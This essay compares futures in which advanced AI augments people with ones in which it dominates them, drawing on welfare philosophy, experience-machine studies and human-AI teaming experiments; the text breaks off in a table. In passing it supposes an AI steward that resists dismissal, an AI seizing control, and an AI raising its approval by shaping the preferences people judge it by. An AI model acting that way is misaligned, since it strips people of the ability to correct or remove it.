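# Human augmentation or domination by advanced AI: how the two are told apart

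## The question, four test cases and the basic terms

Advanced AI could make people healthier, richer and more capable. It could also leave them under rulers they did not choose, whether machines or the few people who command them. Augmentation means using AI in ways that make people better off or more capable while they keep a say over its use. Domination, an older term from political philosophy, means that someone or something can interfere in a person's choices and she has no way to check that power, even if it is never used.

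If AI comes to do most things better than people do, including medicine, research, law and public administration, what distinguishes a future in which it serves people from one in which it rules them? The AI's work alone does not distinguish the two. For example, an AI that allocates hospital beds would give patients the same beds whether or not the hospital's board could switch it off.

### Present AI and superintelligence

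AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person approving each step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that bear on AI research are getting harder to measure.

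The same models do worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, which is simple when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but hard when success is vague or slow to appear. Success at governing a country is mostly vague and slow to appear, so a long time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about how well an AI would govern.

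Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work. By definition, its judgement would no longer fall short of a person's. It would probably also have the advantage of speed and numbers. A system that runs in many copies, each thinking hundreds of times faster than a person, could replace a whole ministry or company as well as a clerk.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless developers slow down on purpose. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Such an AI would not yet be a superintelligence, although it might go on to build one. The forecast starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, now makes AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and from METR's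 guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a range that wide is weak support for a forecast of a particular year.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The term "existential risk", often used by writers who worry about such systems, covers more than extinction, though many readers take it to mean only that. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies it to threats that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or permanently destroy most of its chances of developing in a desirable way. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that Ord counts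 this potential as destroyed even if some remote chance of recovery or some minor kinds of flourishing remain. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, three of which can occur without extinction. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in a good way but later ruins its prospects permanently. In flawed realisation, the class most directly relevant to AI, humanity reaches maturity in a way that achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can fix this afterwards. Bostrom's main example is an enormously rich civilisation of machines that have replaced biological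 minds but happen to lack consciousness, so no one is there to enjoy the wealth. He also allows for a future full of very happy minds that still lacks some other crucial ingredient, which he does not name.

Ord's counterpart is the unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He distinguishes three kinds by how many of the inhabitants want it, and the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives examples. In one kind, the enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In another, the undesired dystopia, nobody wants the arrangement but it persists. An example is a society invented by the essayist Scott Alexander, which has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours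 a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it lasts without a tyrant because nobody can safely be the first to stop.

A desired dystopia is a dystopia that most of its inhabitants want. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects Ord's examples, which include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and a world whose people replace themselves with unfeeling machines because they do not realize what they are losing.

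Ord and Bostrom each argue that a future can be catastrophic even if the people in it like it, though saying so may seem presumptuous. Ord compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, who does not suffer at the time but loses most of what it could have become. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, he argues, they could pick a future that only looked best at the moment of choosing. Both arguments rest on the assumptions that people can be mistaken about what is good for them and that something much better was within reach. Anyone who rejects either assumption has no reason to call such a future catastrophic.

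The assumption that something better was possible also explains why a comfortable future can still count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord compare a future with what humanity could have had, not with present living standards. As the EA Forum entry observes, a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, could therefore call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might see no disaster in Bostrom's unconscious machines. Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative, so a critic who calls some AI-run future an existential catastrophe has to say what values that judgment rests on.

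By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, so by his definition the decline of *Homo sapiens* is not a catastrophe if worthy successors carry on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, focus on human beings and distinguish three things that could be lost: biological survival, the capacities of civilisation, and people's influence over where civilisation is heading. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them and to their societies. It is permanent when no realistic way to regain that influence remains. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, which people could reach while numerous and prosperous. They count it as existential only if the loss is large enough to curtail humanity's potential, and they concede that deciding whether it is also takes a value judgement.

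Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. These definitions could lead to different conclusions about a permanent AI ruler that is very likely to govern well. People would have given up many possible futures, but the expected value of the remaining futures might still be high.

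### Welfare and influence as two axes

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and some include control over one's own life. Influence is the ability that disempowerment takes away, and researchers define and measure it in several ways. Ord illustrates it by comparing humans with other species. If enough humans wanted to, they could choose among a great variety of futures, while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, because humans have greater mental abilities and hence more power. A chimpanzee in a well-run reserve may have good welfare, eating well and living long, but it has no influence over whether the reserve stays open.

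Treating welfare and influence as separate axes gives four combinations.

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| High welfare | People live well and can change the arrangements they live under | People live well under arrangements they cannot change |
| Low welfare | People govern themselves and live badly, through poverty or poor decisions | People live badly and cannot change it, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or the society of electric shocks |

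The serious disagreement is about lives with high welfare and low influence. Hardly anyone objects to a life that is high on both or defends one that is low on both. Low welfare with high influence is a familiar human condition, and people in it can at least try something else.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expects a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule humanity permanently. This was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo writes that many people she met in San Francisco regard such a handover (a deliberate transfer of authority over society from people to AI) as one of the better outcomes. She finds it closer to dystopia. She cannot see what democracy would mean in that world, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. Her essay is good evidence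 that people hold this view, but she had lived in the city for three weeks, so it is poor evidence of how many do.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has met the same expectation across the industry and calls it a "silent consensus". He says people share it because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's 2026 report *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. By late November 2026 the disagreement had reached company leaders. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) describes some Anthropic employees as favouring transferring authority to AI in many cases, and executives at Meta and OpenAI as opposing it. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

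Bostrom and Ord do not resolve the disagreement, though both make points the critics can use. Bostrom argues that people who are deeply unsure what is valuable should preserve their ability to recognise value and steer towards it, since they may learn better. This argument for keeping options open weakens as people grow more confident that the ruler knows better, and it does not by itself show that influence matters for its own sake. Ord concludes that an AI seizing control without killing everyone "could easily be an existential catastrophe", because humanity would have permanently ceded its future, but he adds that with luck the outcome could be good or decent. This leaves unclear whether the permanent loss of control is itself the catastrophe or only creates a risk of one.

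The table also does not show change over time, though a people with plenty of influence may use it to give up all their later influence. And it treats "people" as a single body, so a society in which ten people make every decision for ten million others does not fit neatly into any cell.

### The four cases

Four imagined cases illustrate these differences. In all of them, people are healthy and comfortable, and the AI is very good at its job.

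The assistant is an AI that helps a hospital doctor and makes better diagnoses than she does. She reads its recommendation and can overrule it, in which case the patient gets the treatment she has chosen. She also keeps her own skill in diagnosis, which gives her a basis for disagreeing with the AI.

The removable steward is an AI that runs a state's administration. It collects taxes, pays pensions, issues permits and schedules operations in public hospitals, and it does all of this well. Voters can dismiss it, and there are people who could take over its work. The case needs both conditions, because the right to dismiss the AI is of little use if nobody remembers how to do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

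The irremovable steward provides the same services to the same standard as the removable one, but nobody can dismiss it. Perhaps the constitution forbids dismissal, the AI would resist it, or the last officials who could do its work retired long ago. The voters may have installed the AI themselves. It governs well, but the residents have no means of making it do so. Since they would receive the same pensions and operations from either steward, anyone who judges the two differently has to explain the difference by the power of dismissal.

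The owners are a few people whose AI does nearly all the productive work and obeys them completely, so an engineer would find nothing wrong with it. Everyone else lives well on payments from the owners, about as well as the residents do under either steward, but has no way to enforce those payments. No court will order the owners to pay, no election can replace them, and a strike would be useless because they do not need anyone's labour.

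## What welfare is and whether control is part of it

Whether people live equally well under the removable and the irremovable steward depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out three standard answers: pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of objective goods.

### Three theories of welfare

Hedonism holds that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The power to dismiss a ruler adds nothing in itself by that measure. Residents under the steward they cannot remove are worse off only if their situation bothers them, and they could be better off if they dislike elections.

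A common objection to hedonism involves a choice between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure but lives as long as the chooser likes. If only total pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life is better, yet many people would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, as people who have experienced both can tell. A follower of Mill could rank the pleasure of running one's own affairs above the pleasure of being looked after. Critics reply that the theory is no longer hedonism if something other than pleasantness makes a pleasure better.

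On a desire theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. The same steward can then be bad for one resident and harmless to her neighbour, if the first wants a say in government and the second does not care. But not every satisfied desire seems to help. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires with no obvious benefit. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life.

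That still leaves the case of a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what such a life is like. Because of cases like this, other theorists count the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. People born under the irremovable steward would be much like the monk, since they would never have seen any other kind of government.

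Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. The philosophers James Griffin and Connie Rosati have defended autonomy as a good of this kind, meaning roughly that a person lives her own life, with information and reflection. Autonomy in this sense does not immediately distinguish the two stewards, because under either one a resident can choose her friends, her beliefs and how she spends her days. Under the removable steward she also has a vote, but only one among millions. Anyone who thinks autonomy makes the difference between the two has to add collective self-government to the list, or argue that private choices are less one's own under a ruler nobody can remove.

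Critics call list theories elitist because these theories imply that contented people may lack something they neither enjoy nor want. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, under which the listed goods benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. That answers the critics, but it also means that residents who have no interest in controlling their steward lose nothing by being unable to control it.

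### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person likes, such as writing a great novel, while she floats in a tank and believes it is all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality nobody has manufactured.

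Nozick then added machines to supply what the first one lacked. A "transformation machine" would turn a person into whoever she would like to be. A "result machine" would bring about in the real world any result she would have produced herself. The result machine closely resembles the stewards, because its effects are real and only the person's own part in them is missing. Nozick was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us", which he said of all these machines. In 1989 he added that people want to actually choose freely, not just appear to.

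Later experiments cast doubt on what the refusals prove. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

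De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. 21 of 24 people chose to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half chose to stay when they were really a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard attributes the original refusals to enter the machine to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. However, his samples were small, and his scenarios make the machine the status quo, so they may bias people towards staying.

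Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. About 55% of respondents thought the stranger should choose the machine. These respondents may still have valued reality, but less than the large gain in pleasure the machine offered. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) therefore made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

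The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rowland's study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland can fairly reply that he asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly between the options. A bigger problem is that participants didn't have to give anything up to choose reality, so even someone nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. Rowland's result is therefore evidence that people give reality some weight, but it does not measure how much.

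Comparing two equally good stewards has the same weakness, because people give up nothing by preferring the one that voters can dismiss. A more informative question is how much worse a removable steward could be before people would give up the right to remove it. Status quo bias could also affect the answer, since people in democracies already have a vote. To correct for it, a researcher could ask people to imagine that they had always lived under the irremovable steward and could now gain the power of dismissal by accepting somewhat worse hospitals.

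One change in Weijers's wording does concern control. In an earlier version of his test, people in the machine really made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 respondents recommended the machine. In the later version, people only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and the share recommending it was about six percentage points lower. With samples of this size, that difference could easily be chance.

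### Three ways control could matter

People who value control may be making any of three claims. The instrumental claim is that control is useful because it protects welfare, as when voters dismiss a steward whose hospitals are failing. The constitutive claim is that having control is itself part of a good life, as friendship may be. The independent claim is that control matters for reasons apart from anyone's welfare, so taking it away can be wrong even if nobody's life goes worse.

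If an AI reliably provides everything else that people need, the instrumental claim fails, because control has nothing left to protect. The thought experiment stipulates that the irremovable steward is good, but no real government would come with that guarantee. Someone would have to judge that the AI is reliable and will stay so, and thirty good years are limited evidence about the next three hundred. The power to dismiss the AI protects people if that judgement is wrong.

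The constitutive claim, that control is itself part of welfare, holds if autonomy is an objective good and includes a say in government. It also holds on a desire theory for people who want that say, but hedonists have to reject it. Even where it holds, control is one good among several, and a large enough gain in health or happiness could outweigh it. A person could accept the claim and still choose an excellent steward that can't be removed over a mediocre one that can.

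The independent claim does not depend on any theory of welfare or on how well the AI performs, but it does require rejecting welfarism, the view that welfare is the only thing that ultimately matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can have firm views about what is good for people and still oppose forcing it on them. Republican philosophers, who argue that a ruler's benevolence is not enough, can appeal to this claim without showing that the residents' lives go badly.

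Welfarists can reply that people do have rights, but that each right is based on some benefit or harm. The right not to be tortured, for example, protects people from suffering. It is hard to find such a benefit in the right to dismiss a ruler who will never fail, so a welfarist who thinks the residents have that right probably needs the constitutive claim that control is itself part of welfare.

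### Adaptive preferences

Asking the residents whether they are satisfied would not settle the matter. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Yet if welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster calls wants that people adjust in this way adaptive preferences. He thinks the adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

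The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar objection to measuring welfare by happiness. He wrote that a hungry, homeless and sick person may score well if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, compares Sen's view with two accounts of adaptive preferences that appeal to an objective standard. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who keeps a list of capabilities everyone should have, applies the term to people who do not want items on that list because of injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit. Serene Khader defines a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably not have formed it in better ones.

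A resident may have no wish to dismiss the irremovable steward. Elster would judge that preference by how it formed. It is suspect if she lost interest in dismissing the steward because she couldn't. It is not suspect if she helped to install the steward after careful thought, when she could still have refused, though her grandchildren's contentment might be. Nussbaum and Khader would ask whether she lacks something a flourishing life requires. Their definitions cannot settle whether control is part of welfare, because whether a flourishing life requires control is the point in dispute.

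Researchers also disagree about how common adaptation is. Robeyns reports a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, the choice of whether to stay depended heavily on past deprivation. David Clark, reviewing research on poor countries, found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to deprivation. Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a practical obstacle, or a sensible trade-off, for a distorted preference. For example, a resident who never thinks about politics may prefer to spend the time on other things.

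Adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances is not always a mistake. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. People who accept growing old, for example, are usually better off for it. Widespread reports of misery would still count strongly against a steward, but widespread reports of contentment could mean either that it governs well or that people have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

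An AI makes the problem worse because it could influence the preferences by which people judge it, whereas the fox changed his own mind. If officials rate a steward by public approval, it could raise its score by shortening hospital queues or by convincing people that long queues are normal. Both would count as improvements on a simple desire theory. Asking what people would want if they were fully informed is a better test, but it is hard to apply if the steward is also their main source of information. Voters who can dismiss the steward still face this problem, because the steward may influence whether they ever want to.

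AI can also influence people in a milder way, without anyone intending it. Language models have measurable political and moral leanings, and users who take their answers as neutral information may adopt those values without noticing, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). The paper also points out that AI can show people options they would never have considered, which would work against adaptation.

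### Evidence on autonomy and wellbeing

Psychologists have studied whether people who feel autonomous are better off. Much of this work uses self-determination theory, which holds that all people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others), and that meeting these needs makes them better off (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, 2017). Some researchers doubt that autonomy matters as much outside Western cultures.

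*Leader autonomy support in the workplace* (Slemp, Kern and colleagues, 2018) combined 72 studies covering 32,870 people and found that employees who feel that their supervisors support their autonomy tend to have higher wellbeing. Such support also correlated strongly with autonomous motivation, which comes from the employee herself, but was unrelated to motivation that comes from outside pressure.

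These are correlations, so they cannot show that the support caused the wellbeing. Supervisors may give more freedom to employees who are already cheerful and motivated, and good employers may offer both freedom and better pay. The studies also measured support as employees perceived it, and happy employees may rate their bosses more generously.

Even if the support causes the wellbeing, it comes from a superior whom employees usually cannot dismiss. A steward that people could not remove could give them the same kind of support if it was considerate, explained its decisions and left them plenty of choice. The findings are therefore better evidence of how a ruler should treat people than of whether people need the power to remove it. They are most relevant to the assistant, where the question is how much of the doctor's daily work remains her own.

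Experiments in which people can hand over a decision come closer to testing whether they value control for itself. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, some participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that bargained for them, saying they wanted to stay "in control". The study suggests that reluctance to give up a decision may outweigh the economic gain from doing so. But some of these participants may have distrusted the AI and wanted control as protection, which fits the instrumental claim. Evidence for the constitutive claim would have to come from people who trust the AI completely and still pay to decide for themselves.

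### Work and purpose when effort is no longer needed

An AI that does everything well could also take away people's sense of purpose, even if they can dismiss it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults to each rate nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. People were less willing to delegate a task if they expected automation to make it less fulfilling. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than professional work or health. When answering in their own words, many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final decision. These are opinions about imagined services, and they might change after a year of use.

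Unemployment today is an uncertain guide to a future without work. People who lose a job usually lose income and standing too, while most of their neighbours keep their jobs. Under either steward everyone would have an income, and being out of work would carry no stigma if nobody had a job. Some of the harm would probably disappear, but people might still want to be useful to somebody.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what would be left for people if superintelligence arrived safely and they used it well. He calls the result a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. This goes well beyond the end of paid work, because an AI could do almost anything better, including the things people do for their own enrichment, as *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains. In the shallower utopias of earlier writers, for example, people still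 get sick, but everyone gets excellent free care, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*.

Many values would survive because they never depended on anyone's effort being needed. These include pleasure and the enjoyment of music, or of a chess game that a computer would play better. According to Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a critical review, much of the book it reviews argues that social life could supply enough purpose. If a friend wants to spend the evening with you, a more entertaining machine would not give her what she wants. Achievement is harder to save when its point was the result. A medical researcher who wants to cure a disease has nothing left to do once the AI has cured it, and solving the same problem again as a puzzle would not be the same achievement.

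Bostrom's assumption that the AI does what people ask also means that people could lose their purpose without losing control. Residents under the removable steward could feel as useless as those under the irremovable one. But residents under the removable steward would still decide whether it stays, a task that a machine could not take over without changing the arrangement. Control therefore has some value as a source of purpose, though voting every few years would occupy little of their lives.

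One reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* objects that the book surveys possible answers without making specific predictions. Bostrom compares the book to a particle accelerator in which he smashes values together to see what they consist of, so it may be wrong to expect predictions from it. Bayesian Investor argues that Bostrom is too attached to the values of present-day Western academics. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and someone who lived for millions of years might stop caring about it.

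If so, the need for purpose could be a passing feature of human culture. Bostrom expects that human nature would become fully malleable, so people who missed being useful could have the feeling removed. This raises Elster's problem again, of whether the change would cure them or only make them content with less. The answer would depend partly on whether they chose the change and could still reverse it.

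## Complementarity: when AI adds to people and when it replaces them

In Bostrom's post-instrumental world, AI no longer needs human help. The researchers who first proposed that computers could help people think were planning for an earlier period, when people and machines would each supply what the other lacked.

### Augmentation in the 1960s

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership between people and computers to that between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect depends on the tree for food, and the tree cannot reproduce without the insect. Licklider had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. A computer could do that work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

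Licklider contrasted symbiosis with "humanly extended machines", systems that their designers had wanted to automate completely but could not. Their operators do whatever work is left over, and are there "more to help than to be helped". He conceded that machines would probably do most thinking better in the distant future, and guessed that symbiosis might last 15 years, or perhaps 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

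The word "augmentation" comes from Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He used it to mean increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. In his main illustration, an architect designs a building on a hillside with the help of a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk". The computer draws the view from the road and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight at drivers on midsummer mornings, but the architect makes every design decision. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods, so he expected people to need new ways of working as well as better computers.

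His clerk could not have designed the building by itself. Once a computer can, it is no longer obvious that the architect adds anything.

### What it means for a team to do better

"Complementarity" has two meanings. On a task, a person and an AI complement each other if they do better together than either does alone. In the economy, AI complements people if it makes their work more valuable. One can occur without the other. For example, a translator and an AI may produce better translations together than either could alone, while translators' pay falls because many more people can now do the job.

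*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 paper on predictions made with AI, treats complementarity in tasks as a yes-or-no property, determined by comparing the team's errors with the person's and the AI's. Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right on her own, the AI gets 90 right, and the doctor using the AI gets 86 right. The AI has helped her get six more diagnoses right, but it would have gotten four more right than the two together if it had decided alone.

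*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it "human augmentation" when a team beats the unaided person and "synergy" when it beats both the person and the AI. The doctor's team shows augmentation but not synergy. This definition of augmentation covers only performance, so it would apply even to a worker who had no say in how her employer used the AI.

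The doctor's figures could arise if she corrects four of the AI's ten errors but overrules it on eight patients it had diagnosed correctly. The team then scores 90 + 4 − 8 = 86. To beat the AI, she has to correct more errors than she introduces. If she had made the same four corrections and left the correct diagnoses alone, the team would have scored 94. This arithmetic doesn't count cases where the doctor and the AI might together reach an answer that neither would have proposed alone.

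### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and her co-authors combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, teams outperformed people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

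The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

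Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling a program that can. This hypothesis fits both results.

The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 on tasks that required choosing among fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, although there were few such results and the gain could be chance. When making a picture, a person may supply the idea and leave the routine detail to the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the AI beforehand, so researchers have barely tested the arrangement closest to Licklider's.

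The hospital doctor with the assistant is in the unfavourable position, because the AI diagnoses more accurately than she does. On this evidence, some patients probably miss out on a correct diagnosis because she can overrule it. Anyone who wants her to keep that power has to accept these errors or point to a benefit that average accuracy does not capture, such as protection against a rare and serious failure.

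*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of these experiments predate the leading language models and used older systems, typically ones that sort things into categories. It also lists large gains from generative AI. New customer-support agents became at least 30% more productive, and 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks. Consultants worked faster on tasks the AI could do well, but on a task just beyond its abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. These studies compared people with AI to people without it, so they cannot show whether people with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

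### Experiments with newer models

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people on questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident the model and the people were raised the score to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

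Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%, but a gap of 0.6 points on 122 questions could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. They did not improve significantly when the model was wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more room for improvement but no reliable way to achieve it. The study put 3,957 questions to 416 people. The questions resembled those that arise in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always picked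 the right answer when the two differed would have scored 78%.

The researchers tried many rules for deciding which answer to use. Across 260 combinations of data, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than relying on the better source alone. Help from the AI also made people agree with it more often, including when it was wrong. Without help, the groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they could see three answers suggested by Sonnet, that fell to 20.6%, while their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points.

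Shi and colleagues did not establish that the help caused these changes, and their participants were online workers, so experienced doctors or auditors might do better. They also chose material on which AI models scored below 70%, and people would probably find fewer errors to correct in work that AI does well. Still, people's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other, so a human check can catch some errors that a second AI would miss.

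*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) did find a clear gain. In its experiment, people managed stock with advice from a language model that was given a conventional planning algorithm's output. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person using only the algorithm and the language model using the algorithm without a person. The gain was very unlikely to be due to which people happened to take part. But the experiment covered only three inventory problems, so the gain might not carry over to others.

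### Why better AI leaves less room for correction

An AI that is right 90% of the time gives nine right answers for every wrong one. A doctor who reviews its answers improves on it only if she is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. Even if she corrected every error, wrongly overruling 2% of the right answers would make her less accurate than the AI alone.

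This would be less of a problem if she knew which answers to doubt, but the recent experiments suggest that neither people's judgment nor the models' own confidence is a good guide to which ones are wrong. If she never overrules the AI, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. She could still be useful in parts of the job where the AI is weak, such as examining a frightened child. Her work would then start to resemble that of the operators in Licklider's humanly extended machines, who did what the designers had failed to automate.

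Even as AI improves, there is still reason to keep a person in charge, because a system's average performance on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it will behave if someone tampers with it or if it pursues the wrong goal. But a doctor can protect patients against such failures only if she can recognise them, and she may not learn to do so by practising on routine cases where the AI is nearly always right.

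### How technology changes the value of work

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks that people or machines can perform. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This reduces demand for the people who used to do them, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks that people still do. Wages can therefore rise or fall. Workers' share of income falls in the industries that automate, unless new tasks for people offset the loss.

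In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use this approach to distinguish five kinds of technology. They judge each by its effect on the value of expertise. Expertise is valuable when it is both useful and scarce. For example, air traffic controllers earn about three and a half times as much as school crossing guards, mainly because controllers need years of training and guards need a few days at most.

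| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged |
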